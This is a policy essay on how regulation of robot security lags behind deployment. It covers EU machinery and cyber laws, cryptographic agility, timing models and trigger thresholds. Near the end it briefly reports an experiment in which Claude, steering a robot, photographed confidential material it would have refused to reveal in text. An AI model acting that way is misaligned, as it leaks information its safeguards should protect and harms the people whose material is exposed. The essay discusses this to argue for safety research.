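The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial robots, illustrates the middle delays. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Negotiators reached an informal deal on 15 December 2022, and the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 29 June 2023 (European Sources Online, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery*, 2023). Formal approval of the agreed text took six of the 26 months between proposal and publication. The law applies from 20 January 2027, after a 42-month transition period (Murphy, *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, 2026).

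Even 42 months can be too short, because the law sets goals and makers rely on technical standards for the details. A European committee began work on EN 50742, the standard for the law's security duties, in summer 2024. The standard was still in its final vote in October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*. Makers who waited for the finished version had less than four months before the duties applied. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* had asked the Commission in January 2026 to postpone the duties to match the date of a later law. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July but did not change the date for the security duties.

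### Governance lag and how to measure it

Liu defines "governance lag" as the delay between a measurable change in how people deploy embodied AI and a response from institutions that can deal with the consequences. He presents it as a form of the older "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law. He divides it into three lags and proposes a way to time each.

| Lag | When the clock starts | When it stops |
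|---|---|---|
| Observational | Companies deploy robots | Authorities can reliably see the deployment and its effects on work |
| Institutional | Authorities verify a signal | An institution makes a substantive response |
| Distributive | Wages, hours or regional jobs measurably change | Support reaches the affected workers or regions |

A substantive response has to change an enforceable obligation, start a formal review, activate a funded scheme or deliver material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't end the measured response time. Liu also asks how many deployments the reporting covers, because an authority can respond quickly to the robots it knows about and miss most of the others.

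He has not yet measured any of these lags, and he writes mainly about jobs, but the method suits security well. The last lag would run from when a repair exists to when it reaches owners' robots, so Unitree's 2025 promise to send out fixes for its Bluetooth flaw would not end it. Coverage matters as much as speed. If a hypothetical regulator gets every reported flaw repaired within a month, but only 30% of robots come from makers that report flaws, the other 70% stay exposed.

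The EU has begun to shorten the observational lag for security. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident or a flaw that attackers are exploiting. A fuller notification must follow within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). But makers don't have to report flaws that only researchers have exploited, and researchers found most of the known flaws in robots.

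Liu would also require large users of robots to report each system's model version, maker, installer, site and operating hours. He wants this mainly to track effects on work, but it would be at least as useful after someone discovers a security flaw. An authority that learned of a weakness in one AI model could use the register to look up every hospital and warehouse that used it. The register would also give attackers a list of targets, so the authority would have to guard it carefully.

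### What the rules require, and when

In December 2026, the rules that deal with robot security range from laws in force to drafts. The table lists them by date.

| Rule | Date and status | What it requires on security | Robots it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published February 2025, voluntary | Makers and installers consider attacks that could make an industrial robot unsafe | Home, service and medical robots |
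| EU radio equipment rules | In force since 1 August 2025 | Internet-connected devices protect networks, personal data and payments | Robots with no internet connection |
| China's standard system for humanoids and embodied AI | Released 28 February 2026 | Nothing by itself, since it sets priorities for future standards | All robots, until binding standards follow |
| US restrictions on foreign robots | Since July 2026 | No security level, but most new foreign models can't get authorisation | American robots and foreign models already authorised |
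| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, security updates, reports of attacks | Cars, medical devices and purely military robots, and for most duties robots sold earlier |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Protection of safety-critical software, resistance to attacks that could cause injury | Cars, weapons, most connected household appliances, and robots sold earlier |
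| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 | AI that resists attacks | Robots in uses that are not on the list |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 | The same, but through the Machinery Regulation where the robot is a machine | Products in which AI has no safety role |
| ISO standard for robots that must balance | In development | Not settled | Home robots, since it is for industrial ones |
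| US bills on robot purchases | Proposed | No security level, but federal agencies couldn't buy robots from China and other rivals | Robots that private customers buy |

The EU's Machinery Regulation contains the most specific duties on physical attacks. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of any change to that software. Makers must enable a log of safety software versions that lasts five years after each upload. A robot whose behaviour evolves by itself must stay within its defined task and space. An outside body must check any machine learning with such behaviour that performs a safety function.

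These duties concern hazards to health and safety, so they don't cover a hijacked robot that only films people. The radio equipment rules already require connected devices to protect personal data, and the Cyber Resilience Act will add broader security duties in December 2027.

Robots that have to balance pose another problem. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut the power to its motors once it has stopped, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. The law allows a monitored stop that keeps the power on, and an ISO committee is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, on how to do this safely. Until it is finished, makers have to work out their own solutions. Their choice also affects security, because if a stop command makes a robot collapse, an attacker who can send that command to a whole fleet can make every robot fall onto whatever is beneath it.

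The AI Act's dates are the easiest to misread. In 2025, Perlo and colleagues complained that the act's overlap with the machinery rules produced confusing requirements. The EU responded in July 2026 by taking machinery out of the part of the act that applies directly to products. The amending law, also on EUR-Lex, instead requires the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects this to spare machine makers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

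Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the wait, calling it a "two-year limbo". It argues that makers can follow voluntary standards in the meantime, but that standards can't create protections missing from the law. This criticism is fair for risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, but weaker for hacking, because the Machinery Regulation's security duties begin in January 2027. The original AI Act was not due to cover AI in machinery until August 2027, so the delay adds one year.

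Chinese firms make about 95% of the world's humanoids, so a binding security standard in China could eventually matter more than any of these laws. The system released in February is only a plan for writing such standards. According to Liu, it sets priorities in six areas but doesn't require regular reporting on where robots are in use.

The American measures deal with a robot's country of origin. The Commerce Department also opened an investigation in September 2025 that could lead to tariffs on imported robots.

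### How long cars took

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the internet to take control of a Jeep on a motorway, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The repair was quick. The mobile network blocked the researchers' route within days, and the company posted USB sticks with new software to owners. But Miller and Valasek had been sharing their work with the company for about nine months by then, and university researchers had shown in 2011 that an attacker could take over a car remotely.

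An industry-wide cybersecurity rule for cars took more than seven years to develop and fully apply in the EU. A United Nations group that writes vehicle rules set up a cybersecurity task force in December 2016 and adopted UN Regulation 155 in June 2020. The regulation requires a car maker to run an audited system for managing cyber risks and to show that each vehicle type is protected. The EU applied it to new vehicle types from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024.

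International negotiation took the most time, because the rule had to work for dozens of countries and for makers with very different designs. Long product cycles added two more years. Redesigning an older model's electronics can be too expensive, which is why Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan in the EU in 2024. The rule also doesn't apply to cars already on the road. The average car in the EU is about twelve years old, so many unprotected cars will still be in use in the 2030s.

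### How long drones took

The American drone rules began much faster. In October 2015, the US government announced that it would require owners to register small drones, and registration opened on 21 December. The process took two months because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used an emergency procedure and owners only had to fill in a web form. But in May 2017, a court struck down registration for hobby drones because Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored it that December.

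Remote identification lets police identify who is flying a drone overhead, which registration doesn't. The drone broadcasts its identity, its position, and the location of its operator or take-off point. In July 2016, Congress told the FAA to develop standards for remote identification. The FAA published a proposal at the end of 2019, received about 53,000 comments, and published the final rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and pilots by September 2023, but the FAA held off enforcement until 16 March 2024.

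Legal limits on the FAA's power slowed early work on the rule, and Congress removed the main one only in October 2018. The next delay came from disagreement over a proposal to make many drones send their position over the internet as well as by radio. The final rule dropped the internet requirement. The last six months of delay came from a shortage of the small broadcast modules that owners of older drones could attach to comply.

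### What to expect for robots

The next table divides these histories into comparable stages, measured in months, and adds the Machinery Regulation. The regulation's timeline starts in February 2020, when the Commission identified gaps in the older machinery rules.

| Stage | Cars | Drones | EU machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a visible problem to official work on a rule | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Writing and agreeing on the rule | 42 | 54 | 26 |
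| Until makers' first new products must comply | 24 | 20 | 43 |
| Until the rule covers all new products or all users | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 107 | 99 | 83 |

For drones, the timeline starts when registration opened, and the official work starts with Congress's order on remote identification. The totals range from about seven to nine years. If the problem became visible today and robots followed the same pattern, a completely new rule would cover all new machines between late 2033 and late 2035. Assuming five years for a legal measure is therefore optimistic unless drafting is already under way.

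Three cases are a small sample, and because all of them ended in a binding rule, a base rate taken from them makes the wait look shorter than it is. The United States still has only voluntary guidance on car cybersecurity, eleven years after the Jeep recall, so an American planner who expected in 2015 to see a rule within nine years would have been wrong.

Security measures could reach robots faster than they reached cars. Robot makers already send software to their robots over the internet and release new models every year or two, so the stage that took car makers an extra two years could be much shorter. Lawmakers can also extend existing laws instead of starting again. In the EU, most of the wait is over, because the Machinery Regulation applies next month and the Cyber Resilience Act a year later. The Cyber Resilience Act will have taken only five years and three months from proposal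 to full application.

Other differences will slow security measures for robots. Cars and drones each had one main regulator in a given country, while the same humanoid might work in a factory and a hospital, under different authorities. The technology is also changing quickly, so a committee that decides in 2027 how a robot must stop may find by 2029 that makers have changed how robots balance. The standards workload is also large. KAN's *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* reports that around 40 proposals for new standards under the Cyber Resilience Act were due for a vote in 2025 alone.

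A serious attack could shorten the negotiations, as public alarm about drones near airports did for drone registration. Measures that need no new legal powers or hardware will be the quickest. A public register of robots could take months, while putting a new kind of security chip in every robot will take years, even with unanimous political support.

### The machines already sold

New rules mostly apply to new products. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product sold before 11 December 2027 has to meet the act's requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date (Springflod, *Article 69 Transitional provisions*, 2024). But the duty to report attacks covers older products too.

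The importance of old machines depends on how fast the number of robots is growing. If the cumulative number built grows by a fraction g each year and nobody retires any, the share older than the rule after t years is

Share = 1 / (1 + g)ᵗ

| Yearly growth in the number built | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubling) | 50% | 12.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 67% | 30% | 13% |
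| 10% | 91% | 75% | 62% |

Humanoids currently belong in the top row or above it. Home cleaning robots are closer to the bottom. If their production keeps doubling every 42 months, as Epoch AI's study found for wheeled robots, about 55% of them will predate a new rule three years after it takes effect.

Fast growth therefore makes old machines a smaller share of the total, which might seem to be a reason to relax. But the number of old machines doesn't fall, and an attacker who wants 50,000 robots doesn't care that they are only an eighth of the total. Fast growth also makes delay more expensive. Suppose makers have built 100,000 robots so far:

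| Yearly growth | Old machines if the rule applies in 3 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10% | 133,000 | 146,000 |

A one-year postponement adds 13,000 unprotected robots if production grows 10% a year, and 800,000 if it doubles every year. The industry asked to move the machinery duties from January to December 2027, a delay that would have done little harm for slow-selling factory equipment but considerable harm for humanoids.

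The calculation also assumes that every robot made after the date follows the new rule, which the EU's AI Act doesn't guarantee. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk AI system before the deadline, it may keep selling that model afterwards, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If half the robots sold in the next three years were such unchanged models, the share with the old design would be 56% instead of 12.5%, even if production doubled every year. The Commission has yet to decide whether its new AI requirements for machinery will include a similar exemption, which would give makers a reason not to improve a model's AI. That decision may matter more than whether the requirements apply in August 2028 or a few months later.

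Retirement removes unprotected robots from use at very different rates. A humanoid that works twenty hours a day may wear out in two or three years, so the unprotected ones would soon be gone. Industrial machines often last 20 years or more, according to IBF Solutions, and EN 50742 doesn't apply to those installed before its publication. Robots bought for laboratories could also last a long time, because they are used lightly.

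The other solution is to bring old machines up to the new standard. Drone owners could do this with a module. Many robots could do it with a software update, if the maker still supports the model and left enough memory and computing power for the new software. The Cyber Resilience Act generally requires at least five years of security support, and more if people can reasonably expect to use the product longer. But a law can't make a bankrupt company write updates, and many of today's humanoid makers may not survive the decade.

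### Why long-lived robots need replaceable cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* doesn't name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

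A robot is harder to change than a web server, which a company can update in a few months, because the robot's security may depend on an algorithm fixed in a chip at the factory. The maker adds a digital signature to each software update that only the holder of a secret key should be able to produce. The robot checks the signature before it installs the update and, in many designs, again each time it starts. EN 50742 covers this second check, called secure boot. Makers often put the first part of secure boot in memory that nobody can rewrite, so that an attacker can't alter the check.

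That protection fails if someone breaks the signature algorithm, because an attacker who can forge signatures can send malicious software that the robot accepts as genuine. If the algorithm is built permanently into the chip, the maker can't replace it with an update. Even if the robot could accept a new algorithm, it could no longer tell the maker's update from the attacker's. The maker therefore has to deliver the replacement while the old algorithm is still secure.

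A remote update could make the replacement in a few days, but if it comes too late, technicians have to visit the robots. If a maker has 200,000 robots in use and each needs two hours of a technician's time, the work would take 400,000 hours, or a year for 200 technicians.

An attacker can record a robot's encrypted video or floor plans today and decrypt them years later, after someone breaks the encryption algorithm. Replacing the algorithm protects only what the robot sends from then on, so a robot in a sensitive place needs the new algorithm before anyone is expected to break the old one.

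A robot with replaceable cryptography needs several things from the start:

- software that can switch algorithms without a new chip
- a second, independent way to verify updates, in case the first one fails
- spare memory and computing power, because newer algorithms can need more of both
- a way to refuse the old algorithm after the switch, so that an attacker can't talk the robot into using it again

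Memory can limit the use of post-quantum signatures on small motor controllers. A common type of digital signature today takes 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, takes between 2,420 and 4,627. The computer that runs a robot's AI model can easily handle the larger signatures, but some of the small processors in its joints may not have been designed for them.

These measures are far more useful for a robot with a 20-year life than for a cheap one that will wear out in two years, where they add little unless the robot handles secrets. A robot sold in January 2027 could still be at work in 2047, but NIST, the American standards agency, proposed in 2024 to stop allowing today's most common signature algorithms after 2035. The December announcement suggests that AI could make some of them fail sooner.

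A fixed algorithm can remain a problem even when robots are short-lived, if the maker uses the same chip in later models. A key that becomes public, as Unitree's did, also has to be replaced, even if the algorithm is sound. The ability to change keys would therefore have been useful long before any AI found a weakness in an algorithm.

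## Choosing and ordering security measures when the date is uncertain

Cryptographers have a similar planning problem. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet, but nobody knows when one will exist, and replacing the encryption takes years. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that the replacement has to come before the computer, and even sooner for data that must stay secret for a long time. A test known as Mosca's inequality puts this in numbers. There is a problem if

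x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption, and z is the time until somebody can break the old encryption. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, the replacement takes 5 years, and the old encryption fails in 12. Because x + y is 15, which is more than 12, anyone who records the data the hospital sends between year 2 and year 5 will be able to read it while it is still sensitive.

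Since z is uncertain, the result is a probability. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts, whose answers imply a 28% to 49% chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 years and a 51% to 70% chance within 15. The hospital in the example would therefore have a better than even chance of a problem. Mosca and Piani work for a company that specialises in post-quantum security, so they gain if customers hurry.

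The threat can also come from an unexpected source. When AI models found weaknesses in current cryptography, z suddenly fell for Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), but they could also shorten y by replacing their own encryption years earlier than planned. A robot maker with algorithms fixed in its chips could not do that, so the ability to speed up replacement is worth paying for in advance.

### Applying the test to robots

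For robots, z is the time until the exposure threshold, y is the time until all new robots have the protection, and x is how long unprotected robots stay in use after that. The security lead time is x plus y.

Suppose a certification scheme for hospital robots takes four years to set up, the robots last three years, and hospitals reach the exposure threshold in six. The last uncertified robots leave service in year seven, a year too late. Setting up the scheme a year faster would solve the problem. So would a software update that brought the old robots up to the standard within a month, because x would fall from three years to almost nothing and the hospitals would have nearly two years to spare.

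The analogy with encryption fails in some ways:

- A broken algorithm fails for everybody at once, while robots become a serious risk at different times in different places. A measure that is a year late can still prevent later attacks.
- Engineers who replace encryption have finished standards to work from. Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* finds very few techniques for interpreting, aligning or controlling robot foundation models, so y may include research that nobody can schedule.
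- Owners can postpone their own exposure. A hospital that keeps enough staff to carry medicine by hand can survive a robot outage, whereas nobody can postpone somebody else's quantum computer.

### Starting now or waiting three years

The illustrative forecast that combined fast, middle and slow scenarios gave a 20% chance that robots would reach the useful-work threshold by the end of 2029, 48% by the end of 2032 and 71% by the end of 2036. A measure that takes three years and starts now, at the end of 2026, has a 20% chance of being late. If it starts three years from now, the chance is 48%. Starting now is worthwhile if

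E < (48% − 20%) × C

C is the cost of being late, and E is the extra cost of starting early. E includes lost benefits and the risk of building something that has to be replaced, but not the price of the measure itself if the planner would pay it later anyway.

If being late would cost $100 million, an early start is worth up to $28 million. Suppose the measure costs $40 million and would be useless if makers changed their designs, and that waiting would remove this risk. With a 50% chance of a design change, the expected waste is $20 million, so the planner should start now. Above 70%, the expected waste exceeds $28 million and the planner should wait.

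It also depends on which scenario the planner believes. The last column gives the highest cost of being early that is worth accepting, as a share of the cost of being late.

| Belief | Late if started now | Late if started in three years | Highest early cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario | 60% | 95% | 35% |
| Middle scenario | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Slow scenario | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Combined | 20% | 48% | 28% |

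The middle scenario gives the strongest reason to start now, because a measure started now will probably be ready just in time. In the fast scenario, it will probably be late anyway. If the loss from starting early is 20% of the loss from being late, only someone confident in the slow scenario should wait. Moving ten points of weight between the fast and slow scenarios changes the combined limit only from 28% to 25% or 31%. The measure's effectiveness matters more, because the limit falls to 14% if the measure would prevent only half the harm.

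Lead time has a less obvious effect. This table assumes that the chance of arrival rises steadily between the forecast years.

| Lead time | Late if started now | Late if started in three years | Added chance of being late | Average added time without protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 0.3 years |
| 3 years | 20% | 48% | 28 points | 1.0 years |
| 6 years | 48% | 65% | 17 points | 1.7 years |

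Delaying the three-year measure does the most damage if being late causes a single fixed loss, but delaying the six-year measure does the most if harm builds up for every year without protection. Attacks on robots can happen in any year, so the last column is usually the better guide, and the slowest measures should start first.

Waiting for better evidence is worthwhile only if the evidence could change the decision. In the earlier illustration, a large repeat order from an unsubsidised customer in 2027 was a useful sign of the fast scenario. If the planner knew today that the order would come, the highest early cost worth paying would be 35% of the cost of being late, compared with 24% if the planner knew it wouldn't. Knowing about the order would change the decision only if the early cost lay between those two limits, so in most cases it isn't worth waiting to find out.

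The formula is easy to abuse because a large enough C makes every measure look worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precautionary spending by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. A fixed budget helps because each measure then has to be better than the alternatives, not just worthwhile on its own.

### Plans for 2030, the mid-2030s and after 2040

A planner who expects commercial scale by 2030 has about four years. A completely new law would probably take seven to nine years, so the plan has to rely on existing standards, update duties and buying rules. Recorded Future recommends checking that robots have no built-in shared keys, putting them on a separate network, watching for connections to foreign servers, and preparing for "emergency robot removal". In its fictional example, a munitions maker buys 100 humanoids, each for about half the price of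 an American model, but has to withdraw them all after a hijacking, and production stops for weeks. A buyer should work out the cost of such a stoppage before choosing the cheaper robot.

A planner who expects commercial scale in the mid-2030s has time for certification and secure hardware, but a law that takes seven to nine years has to be started between 2026 and 2028 to be ready by 2035. For certification, Perlo and colleagues propose safety tests before public use and a document describing each system's training data, its test results and the places it was designed for. An autonomous limousine would face stricter tests than a children's toy. For hardware, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, suggest encrypted channels for authorised human control, safe ways to shut down, and receivers that respond to keep-away signals around places such as oil refineries.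 They would also limit some robots' speed and strength.

If commercial scale comes after 2040, new laws can wait until about 2031, and money is better spent on research and monitoring for now. The Physical AI Safety Institute plans 12-week fellowships, workshops and a free course to recruit more researchers. It puts investment in general-purpose robotics at more than $18.7 billion and says dedicated safety funding "rounds to zero". The institute is asking for donations, so it has a reason to emphasize the gap, but it also cites a worrying experiment in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material that it would have refused to reveal in text. Research into why safety training fails to carry over to robots would be useful whenever robots reach commercial scale.

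| Measure | Scale by 2030 | Scale in the mid-2030s | Scale after 2040 | Worth starting now on every date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying rules, separate networks, removal plans | Now | Now | Now, where robots already work | Yes |
| Enforcing existing update and reporting duties | Now | Now | Now | Yes |
| A register of robots and their known flaws | Now, with rough data | Now | Now, on a small scale | Yes |
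| Safety research and independent testing | Now, with short projects | Now | Now, with longer projects | Yes |
| Replaceable cryptography | Now | Now | Now, in robots built to last | Yes, for long-lived robots |
| New certification before sale | Temporary scheme using existing standards | Start by 2028 | Start by about 2031 | Design work only |
| Compulsory secure hardware | Too late for most robots | Start by 2028 | Wait until designs settle | No |
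| Bans on dangerous combinations of abilities | Only for known dangers | After a trigger | After a trigger | No |

None of the measures marked "yes" limits what a robot can do. Vermeer and colleagues similarly conclude that there are few, if any, comprehensive "no regrets" restrictions on robots' abilities. They would still ban armed, generally capable civilian robots, and they expect that policymakers won't regret setting up the institutions early.

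A planner who can't afford everything should start with measures that take a long time to set up and are easy to reverse. A testing laboratory is one example, because it can test whatever robots makers eventually build. A compulsory security chip takes just as long but is hard to undo, so the planner could pay for the design now and have the requirement take effect only when a set trigger is met. Separating a network takes only weeks, so it can wait until the site orders a robot, but it must be finished before the robot arrives.

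### Timing assumptions in published frameworks

Most published frameworks call for early action without giving a date for commercial scale. Perlo and colleagues expect robots' abilities to expand "in the coming years" and warn that breakthroughs could leave less time to act. The title of their conference version, *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, also gives no date. If their certification scheme takes seven to nine years, the urgency makes sense for any arrival before about 2035, but governments could start the scheme in 2036 if robots reach commercial scale in 2045.

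Perlo and colleagues also give reasons to expect more time. Batteries, computing power and range of motion limit what robots can do, which gives designers a chance to make them safer. But Perlo and colleagues suspect that engineers will produce effective technical solutions only after the risks appear at scale. In Mosca's inequality, y might then not begin until z has run out, which is a good reason to fund research before customers ask for it.

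In a RAND paper, Vermeer and colleagues concede that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive. They want to act now because designs and standards are still easy to change, and they warn that "after the technology arrives, it is likely too late". Recorded Future similarly wants better security before insecure designs become widespread. Both arguments depend on the assumption that today's designs will last. That assumption is more convincing for software and servers, which makers reuse, than for robot bodies, which they replace every year or two.

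The Physical AI Safety Institute is more specific, saying that robotics' main bottlenecks are "years, not decades" from being solved. That could still mean three years or fifteen, which would require very different plans. Third Way's *Are Robots the New Chatbots* describes robotics as developing "more gradually than chatbots", but almost every technology has spread more gradually than chatbots.

Liu deals with the uncertainty most directly, by proposing measures that start when certain changes become visible rather than guessing a date. He accepts that adoption may be slow, because each site has to find the money, pass safety checks, maintain the machines and reorganise its work.

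A planner can look for an unstated assumption in any framework by asking which arrival date would make its advice wrong. If no date would, the advice is either useful whatever the date or too vague to test.

### RAND's advice on unequal costs

Sarma and colleagues, also writing for RAND, examine the common argument that being unprepared for AGI would do more harm than preparing too early. Its supporters point out that early preparation leaves behind useful experts and testing facilities even if AGI comes late. The harms of premature rules are harder to see, and include paperwork that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, and research that nobody does because of the rules.

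Sarma and colleagues recommend measures that work reasonably well in many futures. When a measure makes sense only for certain arrival dates, they want governments to state that assumption openly and revisit it. They treat security as a special case and advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. If AGI could come within a few years, they would start immediately on whatever can be finished quickly.

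They would also tie security measures to what AI has been shown to do rather than to how widely people use it. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. Economic support can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments need to prepare the budgets and legal powers beforehand.

This advice applies well to robots that could be misused for violence, since one capable machine may be enough. It applies less well to attacks on large fleets, where the number of robots matters and the attackers' abilities are a better guide than the robots'. Researchers have already shown that one hijacked humanoid can infect another, and governments don't need to wait for a mass hijacking to set repair deadlines. Sarma and colleagues add that practical obstacles can make an attack less dangerous than it looks in a demonstration.

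### Triggers with measurable levels

If the number of robots grows steadily, the highest trigger level that still leaves enough time for a measure is

Trigger level = threshold / 2^(L/d)

L is the measure's lead time and d is the doubling time. For the production threshold of one million general-purpose robots a year, the formula gives these levels:

| Lead time | Doubling every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
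|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 400,000 a year | 500,000 | 710,000 |
| 3 years | 63,000 | 125,000 | 350,000 |
| 7 years | 1,600 | 7,800 | 88,000 |

Makers will probably ship about 54,000 humanoids in 2026. If shipments double every nine months, they will reach the trigger for a measure that takes three years to put in place in early 2027, and they passed the trigger for a law that takes seven years long ago. At that growth rate, legislators can't wait until a million robots seems likely before they start drafting a new law.

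The same formula works for a single type of site, such as hospitals. If hospitals would reach their exposure threshold at 8,000 robots, and the number of robots in hospitals doubles every year, a measure that takes three years to put in place should start when hospitals have 1,000.

Some risks need triggers that don't depend on production. The trigger levels for dependence and shared platforms are adapted from Liu's warehouse example, which he designed mainly to detect effects on jobs. The other levels are suggestions.

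| What to watch | Trigger level | Measure it starts | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in a sensitive place | Order for the first connected robot | Separate network and removal plan | Yes, at some sites |
| Dependence on robots | Robot hours rise 20% in a year while staff hours on the same tasks fall 10% | Regular practice at working without robots | Varies by site |
| Shared platforms | One platform runs over half of a sector's robots in a region | Separate update keys and a second supplier | Unknown without a register |
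| Attacks that spread | One hijacked robot infects another | Legal deadlines for repairs | Yes, in a test with two robots |
| Server flaws | One account gives access to 1,000 robots | Outside audits of makers' servers | Yes, with DJI's vacuums |
| Reliable work | 99.5% reliability at three jobs for a month, in an independent customer's records | Certification for work near the public | No public record |
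| Harmful ability | Success in half of all attempts at a dangerous task, using harmless props | Limits on access to the control model | Needs an independent tester |
| Long independence | 100 robots work for 30 days without human repair or rescue | A separate way to stop the whole fleet | Probably not |

The two attack triggers have already fired, so the measures tied to them should start now.

Liu admits that triggers can't work until somebody collects the data. Until then, he would use rough signs such as spending on robots, announcements of large deployments and notices of job cuts. Companies may try to avoid a trigger, perhaps by splitting a fleet between subsidiaries. He recommends outside checks, regular revision of the trigger levels and lighter duties for small experiments.

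Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and many other milestones without a dramatic change in policy, partly because people dispute what each milestone means. They would instead use indicators to guide regular assessments. Liu prefers imperfect thresholds to waiting until the damage is obvious.

A sensible compromise is to start cheap measures automatically and set a deadline for deciding on expensive ones. Once robots reach the trigger level, a named official could have 60 days to either start an expensive measure or publish the reasons for not starting it. The official should check the figures every quarter, because production that doubles every nine months grows to about two and a half times its size in a year.

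### The case against acting early

The central difficulty is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone understands its effects. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which the social scientist David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Planners can lessen the dilemma but can't remove it.

Security rules written early may not suit the robots that are eventually built. In September 2025, Vermeer and colleagues suggested banning AGI from robots' control systems and using narrower AI instead. If that ban had become law, courts might now have to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots, counts as AGI. They also suggested allowing software updates only while a robot is connected by wire to an authorised charging station. That would block some attacks, but it would also delay urgent fixes for robots away from their chargers.

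Rules can avoid some of these mistakes by requiring a result and leaving the method open. A rule that a robot must reject commands from strangers will outlast a rule about a particular radio. But makers then depend on technical standards, which can be late, as with the EU's Machinery Regulation. A fixed review date also helps if the government can repeal the rule as easily as it can renew it.

Delay can also deprive people of useful robots. Suppose robots would prevent 500 serious injuries a year in dangerous jobs, and a security rule would delay them by one year. The rule would also lower the chance of an attack that injures 1,000 people by 28 percentage points, preventing an expected 280 injuries. It would then do more harm than good. This is a strong objection to bans and slow approvals, but not to separate networks or repair duties, which needn't delay sales.

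Vermeer and colleagues recommend that robots have only the functions they need for a job, and that makers justify any extra ones. This suits a hospital that needs a trolley to carry medicine, because a trolley without hands can do less damage if someone hijacks it. But applying the principle to every robot would discourage general-purpose robots, whose main advantage is that they can do jobs nobody planned for.

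Security can also become an excuse for protectionism. Vermeer and colleagues warn about hijacked robots and recommend defending the American robot industry in the same paper. Dependence on Chinese suppliers is a security risk, but governments should keep security separate from protecting domestic industry. Security rules should set tests that makers from any country can pass. If a government also wants to pay for a domestic supplier, it should state the cost separately so voters can judge whether it is worth paying.

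Market pressure may make some rules unnecessary. Perlo and colleagues compare safety as a selling point for robots to Apple's use of privacy, but they also expect competition to push makers to sell quickly. Recorded Future expects security to lose out as makers cut costs to win customers. Buyers can see a robot's price and watch it work, but they can't see whether it shares a secret key with every other robot of the same model. Published test results would help buyers reward secure makers, so independent testing is useful even to people who oppose most regulation.

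The objections are strongest against measures that restrict designs before anyone knows which will succeed. They are much weaker against fixing known flaws, such as shared keys, because makers can recognize these as flaws without a forecast.

### Signs that a plan is failing

Missed deadlines are the easiest sign to spot. If a measure expected to take three years still needs three more after a year of work, its chance of being late has risen from 20% to about 29% in the illustrative forecast. The planner should then cut the measure down to the parts that can be ready sooner, or postpone exposure by keeping more people trained to do the robots' work.

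The share of robots with the latest security update can rise even as the number without it grows. If the share rises from 70% to 85% while the fleet grows from 50,000 to 200,000, the number of robots without the update doubles from 15,000 to 30,000. A planner should track both the share and the number, as well as how long makers take to fix a reported flaw.

Waivers for more than one in ten purchases are another warning, because they mean the buying rules are either too strict or too easy to avoid. A hospital can test its plan for removing its robots by switching them off for one shift a year. If the staff can't deliver the medicine on time, the hospital depends on the robots more than it realised.

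A trigger fails if its condition is met and the responsible official makes no decision, even if no attack follows. It also fails if nobody collects the data needed to tell whether the condition has been met.

A plan can also fail by being too strict. Makers might sell robots as toys or research equipment to avoid certification, or hospital staff might keep doing dangerous work by hand because no robot has passed the test. If shipments stall and forecasts keep moving later for several years, the planner should cancel the expensive measures that depended on an early date and continue the register and the research.
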